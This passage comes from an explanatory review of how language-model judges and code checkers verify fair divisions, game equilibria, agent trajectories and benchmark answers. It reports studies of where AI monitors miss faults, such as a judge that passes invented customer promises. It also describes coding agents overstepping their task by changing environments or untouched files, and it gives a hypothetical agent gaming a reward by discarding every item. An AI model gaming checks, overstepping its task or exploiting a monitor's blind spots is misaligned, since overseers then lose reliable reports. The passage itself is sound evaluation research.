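|---|---|---|
| Is your share acceptable? | Own share and own values | Proportionality (75–100%) |
| Is your share acceptable? | Every share, own values | Proportionality (28–47%) |
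| Is your share acceptable? | Every share, plus some of the others' values | Envy-freeness (56–95%) |
| Keep your share or swap? | Every share | Own payoff (65–97%) |

When a division really was envy-free, however, the models reasoned about envy whichever question they were asked. The labels deserve some caution because a language model judge assigned them. A second judge agreed with them fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70, but it was DeepSeek-R1, one of the models whose reasoning was being labelled.

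Extra information can change a judge's verdict even when it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33% of shares when it saw only its own and 19% when it saw everyone's, which makes sense because the other shares may include one it would prefer. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 27% to accepting 44% when it also saw how the other pirates valued the shares. That information shouldn't affect a check for envy, which depends only on how a pirate himself values the shares, so DeepSeek-R1 had probably changed its criterion.

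One version of the experiment comes closer to testing Pareto optimality. The model saw every share, how each of the other pirates valued their own share, and how they valued the model's. It could then swap its whole share with one of them. When some swap would leave both sides at least as well off, every model made such a swap more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time.

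This doesn't show that the models can recognise a Pareto optimal division. A purely selfish player would also accept a swap that helps both sides, and most of the models never made a swap that helped only the other pirate. The models also had only three possible swaps to consider, whereas ten items can be divided among four people in $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways. Such a test can miss improvements. In Ana and Ben's original division, for example, exchanging their whole shares leaves each with 5 points, but exchanging only c and d gives both of them more.

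An overseer who wants a verdict on a defined property therefore has to name that property in the prompt. Han and colleagues also recommend having the model report which criterion it applied. The overseer can then at least tell whether an error came from using the wrong definition or from misapplying the right one.

### Familiar games and anonymous ones

Equilibria leave no such room for differences of opinion, but success on well-known games can still mislead. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model was perfect on textbook games with familiar names. It did far worse on random payoff tables with no name attached:

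| Method | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Play every strategy equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Play the strategy with the least bad worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved small games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The untrained model did much worse than the simple rule of choosing the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had been recalling answers to the textbook games rather than computing them. Solved examples made its performance worse, which they take as a further sign that it was matching templates. After training on two-by-two and three-by-three games, it solved many larger ones, so even a small model can learn much of the method.

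Some of the failures may be due to the strict data format models had to answer in. The larger Qwen3-32B followed it only 8% of the time, so the researchers don't treat its near-zero score as a measure of reasoning. The results also come mainly from one small model, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models.

The scoring was generous in other respects. The model had four attempts at each game, and a program kept the best one. An answer counted as a success if its exploitability, divided by twice the game's payoff range, was below 0.10. The amounts each player could gain by changing strategy alone could therefore add up to a fifth of that range. A strict judge would have to reject many of these successes.

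The program that scored the answers only had to check them. Let $A$ be the table of Row's payoffs, $p$ Row's mix and $q$ Column's mix. Row's best gain from changing alone is $\max_i (Aq)_i - p^\top A q$, and Column's is $p^\top A q - \min_j (p^\top A)_j$. Adding them cancels the middle terms:

$$\text{exploitability} = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^\top A)_j.$$

The first term is the most that Row could earn against Column's mix. The second is the least that Row could earn with its own mix, whatever Column plays. Checking a five-by-five game takes ten weighted averages. A verbal judge could write them all out, although the experiment didn't test this.

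A judge should also prefer calculating exploitability to comparing a proposal with a solver's answer. Nie and colleagues prove that if no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies changes by at most $2\delta$. But the equilibrium that a solver returns can jump after a tiny change in the payoffs. If every payoff is zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but the solver returns only one, so a judge that required a match would reject almost every correct answer.

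### Models that find the equilibrium and then don't play it

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. In one version, the payoffs in dollars are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. Neither player can do better by switching. Against Column's mix, Top earns Row 80/8 + 10 × 7/8 = \$18.75, and Bottom earns 10/8 + 20 × 7/8 = \$18.75. Against Row's mix, Column earns \$15 from either choice. As in the example in the second section, Row's large prize affects how often Column should play Left but not how often Row should play Top.

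Foster tested three open models and three commercial ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Playing as Row in games with these payoff ratios, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they reasoned first and had no random number generator. People in an earlier experiment with the same ratios chose Top 96% of the time.

The models' reasoning suggests that they could work out the equilibrium, although their choices alone would imply that they couldn't. Foster read a random sample of replies, including 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (the last playing as Column). In all 48, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and chose Top because it had to pick something.

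That argument is reasonable for a single choice against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because Top and Bottom then earn the same and choosing Top doesn't lower the expected payoff. It becomes a problem when the opponent can predict the choice. Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent, in which they only had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each reasoned their way to the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies. With a random number tool, the average error of the six models fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. In the game itself, some models often didn't use the tool, and an opponent who knew the habits of four of the six could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

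These results are more encouraging for a judge than they look, because a judge never has to act randomly. It needs the calculation, which the sampled replies got right, at least for a game this small. But a judge can't tell from one move whether another agent is playing a mixed strategy, since a single Top is consistent with any mix that includes Top. Ten Tops in a row would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance if the player mixed half and half.

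A judge that looks only at totals can mistake predictable play for equilibrium play, even over a long record. When a match on Top and a match on Bottom gave Row the same payoff, Gemma 4, playing Row, chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so it chose Top exactly 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium rate, but anyone who knew the order of the list could have predicted every move.

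### A published equilibrium that failed the check

People can also accept a false equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct an error of this kind in the first version of their own paper, which appeared in March 2026. It concerned a bluffing game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. The points are:

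- 3 for the higher claim, or 1 each for a tie
- 4 for catching a bluff, and −4 for the player caught
- −2 for challenging an honest claim, and 2 for the honest player

The first version derived a target for how often players should bluff. Players holding 1, 2 or 3 would claim 6 with probability 2/7, 2/6 or 2/5, an average of 0.34, and would otherwise be honest. Everyone would challenge claims of 5 or 6. For the correction, Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed the best response to these strategies under the payoffs that the game software actually used. A player who switched to it would gain about 1.05 points a round on top of the average of about 1.40 from following the original strategy, so the proposal wasn't close to an equilibrium.

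Nobody challenges a claim of 4, so a player can gain about 0.72 points a round by always claiming 4 when holding 1, 2 or 3. Every claim of 5 is honest under these strategies, so challenging only claims of 6 adds another 0.33. This alternative strategy is a witness short enough to state in two sentences.

The researchers had analysed payoffs that differed from those in their own software, so no language model judge was at fault. A judge that read only the first version would have checked the strategies against the wrong payoffs, and so would a program given those payoffs.

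An exact solver then found a real equilibrium, in which players holding 1 to 3 bluff two thirds of the time overall. Part of it is easy to check by hand. A player holding 1 claims 6 half the time, so this bluff occurs in 1/12 of all rounds, while an honest claim of 6 occurs in 1/6. A third of claims of 6 are therefore bluffs, and challenging one earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so players have no reason to prefer challenging or not.

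The wrong target also affected the paper's conclusions about models. The first version reported that the models' bluffing rate converged to within 4% of the old target, 0.34. But the software had recorded many empty replies as honest claims of 1. Without those replies, the models bluffed in about 52% of the relevant cases in the last two rounds, well above the old target but still below the new one.

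### What benchmark designers ask of their judges

Benchmark designers often avoid relying on a judge for these properties. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built negotiation and auction tasks with known best outcomes, so that a formula can score the result. If $o^*$ is the outcome with the highest total value and $\hat{o}$ is the one that the agents reached, the efficiency ratio is

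$$\text{Eff}(\hat{o}) = \frac{\sum_i v_i(\hat{o})}{\sum_i v_i(o^*)}.$$

The researchers ran 30 auctions with each of two models. Both models achieved the efficient result every time, but one bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 auctions, while the other did so in only one. A judge that read only the bids could not have detected this difference, whereas the scoring formula uses the private values assigned to the agents.

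Replacing a judge with the efficiency ratio changes the criterion, because the ratio doesn't always show whether an outcome is Pareto optimal. An outcome with a ratio of 1 is Pareto optimal, but one with a lower ratio may or may not be. Ana and Ben's original division has a total value of 10 out of a possible 12, a ratio of 0.83, and is not Pareto optimal. Giving Ana everything also totals 10, but is Pareto optimal.

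*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares the efficiency and stability of different ways of pairing participants, such as workers with employers, when language model agents act for both sides. Such a matching is stable if no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current partners, so with ten on each side, a checker has to examine at most 100 pairs. Centralised matching rules generally produced more stable and efficient results than free negotiation between the agents.

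Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do use a judge in *GTAlign* but leave it very little to work out. They train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to treat a conversation as a game between itself and the user. Before replying, the model writes down payoffs for both sides in six situations, each combining a clear or vague question with one of three actions: answering, asking for clarification, or doing both. It then has to identify the Pareto optimal outcomes and choose an action.

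To score this step, a program computes the Pareto frontier, the list of outcomes in the table that no other outcome dominates. The judge, Qwen3-32B, receives this list and the model's explanation, and only has to decide whether the explanation names an action on the list.

The scores are also some evidence about recognition, because the small model was given the whole table and had only six outcomes to compare. It scored between 0.29 and 0.53 on four sets of questions before training, and between 0.90 and 0.96 afterwards. But the test was lenient, because one correct action earned full marks even if the explanation missed others. Naming one of the three actions at random would therefore score at least a third on average.

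The model had also written the table itself, and some tables are very easy. In the example in Zhu and colleagues' prompt, answering a clear question directly is worth 4.2 to the model and 4.3 to the user, more than either gets in any other situation. That outcome is therefore the entire Pareto frontier, and anyone can find it by looking for the largest numbers. Training may have taught the model to write more easy tables like this one, as well as to read tables better.

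The researchers also compare training methods by the Pareto frontier of the replies they produce. The definition printed in the appendix removes a reply only if another is strictly better for both the user and the model. The faulty program in the first section made the same mistake, which matters only when two replies are exactly tied for one side. Such ties are probably rare among scores with many decimal places, so the mistake may have changed little here, but they would be common with whole-number values like Ana and Ben's.

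## How do judges compare with code when the thing checked is an agent's record?

Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests for a shop whose rules require the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before paying. The agent's record, often called a trajectory, lists its tool calls, their results and its final reply to the customer. Whether the agent followed the rule is an exact question, because the eligibility check either comes before the payment in that list or it doesn't. A judge with the whole record has to find the two lines and compare their positions. It can't answer the question from the reply alone, because the customer gets the same message either way.

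The puzzles and games in earlier sections came with all their data. But an agent's record may run to hundreds of lines, and the decisive fact may be in a file that the judge never opens. A judge can therefore reach a wrong verdict because it lacked the evidence, because its prompt directed it elsewhere, or because it misjudged the evidence it had. Longer reasoning can't supply missing evidence, so it helps to know why a verdict was wrong.

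### Screenshots and application state

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks for agents that operate desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. For each of 33 applications, a coding agent wrote a verifier, a program that reads the application's files, databases or internal state. Each task has a checklist, with about seven items on average. One item for the reference manager Zotero requires a collection named "Vision" to be directly inside one named "Papers".

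The researchers had people judge 120 completed runs, then scored the same runs with the verifier and with a language model judge, using the same checklists.

| Agreement with people | Verifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Single checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The chance of at least one error grows with the number of items on a checklist, as it does with the number of constraints in a plan. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all seven items right only 57% of the time, yet its verdict was right on 79% of the tasks. Its errors must either cluster in a few tasks or often fall on tasks that failed another item, where misjudging one item doesn't change the verdict.

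The judge and the verifier also saw different evidence. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps, with the option of requesting more. Screenshots can obscure evidence even in cases that don't call for difficult reasoning. In one example, the agent should have entered "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both into one. The screenshot looks nearly right, but the verifier reads the contents of each cell. In another, the decisive error message was in a terminal window, where a screenshot captures only part of the log.

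The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of reading the application's state than of the value of code itself. Wei and colleagues didn't test a judge that could read the same state. Their choice of tasks also favours code, because they left out 17 tasks with a criterion that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

The verifier was less accurate before it was repaired, agreeing with people on 85.2% of the tasks, or about 102 of 120, only seven more than the judge. To find its faults, the researchers ran agents on 450 simple tasks and compared the verifier's verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The researchers traced 76 of the disagreements to errors in the verifier, and an automated procedure fixed 68 of these.

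One such error involved the photo editor darktable. An agent had correctly tagged three images, but the verifier program looked for the tags in the wrong database, so four of its ten checks failed. The language model saw the tags on the screen and judged correctly.

### A support desk with planted faults

To measure how well a judge detects faults, researchers need to know which runs are faulty. Many rely on people or another model to label them. *FormalJudge* (2026), for example, uses verdicts from Claude Opus 4.5 as its ground truth for agents' tool calls. Mohammadi (2026) instead planted the faults in *trajectory-judge*.

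The agent works at a simulated support desk with seven tools, which look up customers, orders and refund policies, check eligibility, issue refunds, escalate cases and send replies. There are six kinds of case. Two call for a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee, and the agent must escalate the other four, such as an order that the shop has already refunded. A fixed script handles every case correctly. A second program creates faulty runs by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it, so the tool results are still genuine. The final set has 400 runs, with 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six faults.

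Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, to judge these runs in two ways. The reply-only judge received the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The step judge received the whole record and a prompt to check each step against the shop's procedure. A rule checker, a program with eight fixed rules, examined the same runs. The table shows the share of runs that each flagged as faulty.

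| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step judge | Rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | No | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 96% | 100% |
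| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The faults in the first four rows leave the reply identical, character for character, to the reply in the clean run. The reply-only judge saw the same text in both cases, so it can't have detected these faults, even though it appears to catch between a third and three quarters of them.

Its flags on clean runs explain the numbers:

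| Kind of case | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Full refund | 13 of 17 |
| Refund minus a restocking fee | 10 of 17 |
| Already refunded | 10 of 16 |
| The other three kinds | 0 of 50 |

The program planted skipped checks and wrong amounts only in cases where a refund was due. In those cases the judge flagged 23 of 34 clean runs, or 68%, so it was bound to flag a large share of the faulty ones as well. The first two faults can occur in any kind of case, and the judge flagged 34% of them, almost the same as its 33% on clean runs overall. (The rates don't match exactly because the clean versions of 49 faulty runs were not among the 100 that it judged.)

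Mohammadi's remedy is to compare each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Let $\hat{y}$ be 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. If $\tau_k$ is a faulty run and $\tau_k^0$ its clean version, then over $N$ such pairs the **paired discrimination** is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\hat{y}(\tau_k) - \hat{y}(\tau_k^0)\right].$$

A judge scores 1 if it flags every fault and no clean version, and 0 if it gives the faulty and clean versions the same verdict, however many it flags. The reply-only judge scored exactly 0 on each of the first four faults.

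Subtracting the overall false alarm rate, as Youden's J does, isn't enough. The judge flagged 54.5% of runs with those four faults and 33% of clean runs, which gives a J of about 0.22 even though the judge saw no evidence. J is misleading here because the faults are concentrated in the kinds of case where the judge raises most of its false alarms, an imbalance that pairing removes.

Sorting the faults by their consequences doesn't help either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the others. In paired terms the figures are 0.39 and 0.05, and all of that comes from the two faults that change the reply, so the gap doesn't show that the judge notices which faults matter.

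Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the first four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, was an extreme case. As a step judge it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero. An overseer could have learned nothing from its verdicts but something from the steps it named, because in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, it named the step where the fault was.

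### Changing the view and the instruction separately

The 14B step judge differed from the reply-only judge in two respects, since it saw more and had different instructions. Mohammadi therefore also tested the two missing combinations. These are the paired discrimination scores on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged:

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
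| Sees only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Neither prompt worked when the judge couldn't see the agent's steps. When it could, it caught many faults even if the prompt asked only about the reply. Under that prompt, it flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. The prompt caused these misses, because the same model with the same evidence caught all the missed faults when told to check each step.

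The step judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises, even though it could see the whole record and the procedure in its prompt allowed the reply to assert only what the tool results support. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appears in the record. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it.

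The program drew the promises from four fixed sentences. The judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher in all 8 runs that used it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42. Asking it to judge the reply instead of the steps raised its paired discrimination on promises from 0.18 to just 0.26, which could be chance. Taking the majority of three samples didn't help either, because in 32 of the 42 runs that the majority missed, none of the three samples had flagged the promise.

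By elimination, these look like reasoning errors. But Mohammadi didn't try a separate prompt asking the judge to match every claim in the reply to a tool result, and that might have worked.

The rule checker missed the promises because none of its eight rules covers the reply. A program can partly check a reply against the record. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) extracts the identifiers, file paths and numbers from an agent's answer and requires each of them to appear in some tool result. At the support desk, such a rule would probably catch the voucher, because of the number 10, but it would miss the cancelled subscription, which has no number or identifier. The judge already catches the voucher, so the rule would add little.

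The checker also missed the faults where the agent used the wrong tool, because no rule required it to read the refund policy. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact order of steps. The rule caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on the clean runs.

The ninth rule did much worse on ordinary behaviour. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases as the support agent. The original eight rules passed 47 of these runs, and the ninth flagged 27 of the 47. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had escalated a case more than once, and in 17 it had escalated without checking eligibility, a check the procedure requires only before money moves. The rule described how the script worked, which was stricter than the shop required.

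The step judge also did worse on these runs. The original checks found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early, and the judge flagged only 6. In the same session it flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The planted stops always ended with a message that the agent was looking into the matter, but in the 7 runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read like a resolution. The perfect scores on four planted faults come from one small model in one simulated shop, and even there they didn't carry over to faults an agent made by itself.

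A hundred clean runs are also too few to show that the step judge can be relied on. Its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in twenty were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

### Hiding evidence and restoring it

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested errors of view on a larger scale, with seven models and records from four benchmarks. They took verdicts that judges got right with the original record, hid part of that record in ways common in real systems, and asked for the verdicts again. When they merged several tool calls into one, or hid the work that an agent had passed to another agent, judges lost 31% of their correct verdicts. When they cut earlier history, judges lost 20%. Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

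A judge can lose a correct verdict by giving a wrong one or by giving none. When tool calls were merged, judges that simply gave a verdict lost 16.4% of their correct ones, nearly always by giving a wrong one instead. Judges that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient lost 34.5%, made up of 10.6% where they gave a wrong verdict and 24% where they gave none. Declining to answer is often the right response to missing evidence, so an overseer who can follow up on unanswered cases would probably prefer the second kind of judge, despite its higher failure rate.

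Not all of the loss was due to missing evidence. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, the researchers varied what they restored:

| What the judge received on the second attempt | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 23–33% |
| The names and order of the hidden actions | 34–54% |
| The exact hidden material | 74–83% |

Asking the judge again recovered about a quarter to a third of the lost verdicts, so part of the loss came from unstable judgments. The study also started only from correct verdicts, and some of those may have been lucky guesses that the judge would not have repeated anyway. The large difference between the first and last rows still suggests that missing evidence was the main cause.

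A full record may not be enough either, because some facts appear only in the files and accounts that an agent has changed. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a judge that read the agent's record with one that used tools to inspect what the agent left behind. Both used the same model and the same definition of harm. Many of the cases were concrete, such as a stolen file saved under a new name, although harm is not always a formal objective.

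Both judges caught 66 of 127 harmful runs. The judge that inspected the files and accounts caught another 33, the judge that read the record caught another 10, and neither caught the remaining 18. Each judge had gaps that better reasoning wouldn't have closed. In one run, the agent had deleted some documents. The judge that inspected the files couldn't tell a deleted document from one that had never existed, but the record contained the deletion command.

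A single judge given both sources investigated less than one without the record. On the 150 runs of the benchmark OS-Harm, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge without the record. It caught 69% of the harms. Two separate judges, one for each source, caught 77% when a flag from either counted. However, this raised false alarms on 86 harmless runs to 15, from 6 for the record-reading judge alone. On the other two sets of runs, separate judges led by only one or two cases. The drop in tool calls is much stronger evidence than the difference in harms caught, and it suggests that a judge with an account of what happened tends to rely on it instead of checking.

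### Effects that build up over a long log

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, measure eleven ways in which coding agents overstep their task, such as changing files that nobody asked them to touch. Programs handle seven of these, mostly by comparing the code and files before and after the run. For the other four, a language model judge reads the agent's log. To test the judges, three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority label with each judge's verdict. Gemini 3 Flash did best:

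| What the judge decides | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read exactly the files it needed? | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Did it use excessive computing resources? | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Did it change its software environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Did it fail to carry out the instructions? | 72.0% | 0.37 |

Only the first result is clearly good, and it depended on the model. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each agreed with the annotators in 85% of cases, but their kappas were 0.08 and −0.01, which means their agreement was close to what chance would produce.

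Agreement above 90% on resources and environment is no evidence that the judge can find violations, because violations were rare in most kinds of task. On resource use, Gemini and the annotators disagreed on 13 of the 200 runs. Kappa would have been positive if they had both flagged even one of the same runs, but it was not. Assuming that the agreement figure and kappa describe the same 200 runs, the judge missed every violation the annotators marked, and they rejected every one it reported. The same calculation applies to the environment question. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, which does make kappa unstable.

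On instruction following, raw agreement was lowest for Gemini and Claude. Do and colleagues attribute this to having to follow every action through a long log and work out the combined result. Suppose an agent has to move a function to another file and update every file that uses it. It edits four files, a test fails, and it restores one file to an earlier version before editing that file again. Each line of the log is easy to understand, but whether the agent finished the task depends on what the files contain after all the changes. The judge has to keep track of their contents in words, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment had to keep a running total.

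Judges can more easily check whether the agent read the right files, because they can look for each file separately and the order doesn't matter. Resource use, by contrast, builds up over a run. The researchers found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, and they suspect that judges lose track of the total.

Some disagreements may instead come from the judge's instructions. On resource use, the annotators' guidelines include a rule to leave ambiguous cases unflagged. The judge's prompt has no such rule, and it lists "excessive token/compute usage" as a violation without setting a limit. A judge that read the log without error could therefore still flag runs that the annotators let pass.

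These weaknesses affect the benchmark's own findings. In its verdicts on the environment question, Gemini 3 Flash found that the coding agent OpenHands, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. Violations may be more common and more obvious in those tasks than in the 200 labelled runs, but the comparison with annotators gives little reason to trust the exact number.

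## How do programmatic checkers fail, and what happens when agents are trained against a check?

Suppose a program rewards a mediating agent for giving Ana and Ben an envy-free division. The agent could earn the reward by throwing all four items away. Ana and Ben would each have nothing, so neither would envy the other. The program would correctly find no envy and accept the division, because its author forgot to require the agent to hand out every item.

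Code is exact only about the conditions someone wrote into it. The rule checker at the simulated support desk missed every invented promise because none of its rules covered the reply. Checkers also reject correct answers that come in a form the programmer didn't expect. Rerunning the checker doesn't expose either fault, because it returns the same wrong result every time.

### Correct answers that programs reject

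In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models write short texts under as many as twelve constraints at once, such as avoiding a given letter or using an exact number of sentences. Vasileva did all the checking with programs because language model judges would probably struggle with many constraints too. A text passed only if it met every constraint.

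An audit of an earlier version found 5,733 questionable verdicts among 55,962 failures, about one in ten. Nearly two thirds were caused by notes that models added to their responses. A model would write an essay without the letter j, then add a note saying it had avoided the letter j, and the program would fail the response because of the j in the note. Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on forbidden letters, so the check most heavily penalized models that were good at the task.

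To fix this, Vasileva had the models put their final answer between a pair of tags, and scored only that text. This created a new bug because some models quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the program scored the first tagged passage instead of the last.

A language model judge helped to find this bug. Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined 10 to 20 near misses from each of nine groups of constraints, and a person checked every disagreement between the judge and the code. The audit turned up four faults:

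| Fault in the code | Effect |
|---|---|
| Took a quotation of the instructions for the answer | Affected at least 7,581 scored results |
| Counted tables, lists and blocks of data as sentences | 33–59% of sampled near misses on sentence order were false failures |
| Read several separate blocks of data as one | 1,051 false failures on logic puzzles |
| Couldn't read some ways of numbering a list | About 27% of sampled failures on ranking tasks were false |

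The fault with data blocks had cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the logic puzzles from 59% to 15%. Vasileva fixed the first three faults and rescored the responses, but the list reader still has gaps.

The judge looked at fewer than 200 of 223,643 failures. That was enough because a bug affects every response with the feature that triggers it. With one confirmed example, a programmer knows where to look, and the repaired program can then rescore everything. The judge's accuracy mattered little because a person confirmed each report. However, a sample of failures can't include answers that the code wrongly passed.

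In the earlier version, 106 of the 189 logic puzzles had more than one solution, but the program accepted only the one it had stored. Testing each proposed solution against the clues would have avoided this. A checker that compares a proposed equilibrium with a solver's answer, as described in the section on games, makes the same mistake.

Faulty tests also affected SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks for coding agents. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. After an agent edits the code, a program checks that the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and that the tests that passed before still pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once called the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

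In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified (27.6% of the benchmark), drawn from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. A test can reject a working solution by requiring a detail, such as a function name, that the problem description never mentions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tests may explain much of the slowdown. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labelled it "Flawed".

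### Wrong answers that programs accept

Vasileva also examined the responses that passed. One constraint required an exact number of code blocks, and the blocks were empty in 82% of the passes, including every pass by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. According to the paper's summary of the check, blocks must not be empty, so the program was apparently looser than its description. But this requirement wasn't in the prompt, so the models had followed their instructions.

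Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory constraints, such as avoiding the letter e while including the word "telephone", to see which constraint a model would violate. No response met all of its constraints, and Vasileva takes this as evidence that the checkers have no loopholes. But checkers that rejected everything would have given the same result, and the empty code blocks show that these checkers could be too lenient.

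SWE-bench Verified's tests also accept many AI-written changes that project maintainers would not merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it had maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review changes for 95 of its problems. Maintainers can reject working code because it is hard to read or maintain, so these changes were not all wrong answers, but the tests do leave out much of what maintainers want.

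### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

Developers now use checkers to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many answers, a verifier scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use math problems because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution.

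In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable that comparison is. They collected 8,000 answers from four sets of maths problems and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution. Two people checked 200 of the labels and nearly always agreed with them (kappa 0.93).

Three widely used rule-based verifiers all had a precision above 99%, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly correct. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder set of problems. Rule-based verifiers can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The three verifiers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved harder problems, whose answers can take more complicated forms.

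This can distort comparisons between models. On the Minerva Math benchmark, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.7% with rule-based grading and 39.0% with GPT-4o as the grader.

A language model can recognise unusual forms, so the researchers used a small one to recheck answers that the rules rejected. About one in six of the rejected answers was correct. The table shows how well several checking models found these correct answers. It also shows Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six maths benchmarks after training with each combination of rules and checking model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.8% before training.

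| Second verifier | Precision | Share of missed answers recovered | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 58.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 58.1% |
| General-verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.8% |

Adding the small DeepSeek model raised the score by about 3 points. The gain was 2 points when GPT-4o marked the benchmarks, so scoring by rules had slightly inflated it. The better verifiers did not raise the score further, even though General-verifier recovered far more of the missed answers than the DeepSeek model did.

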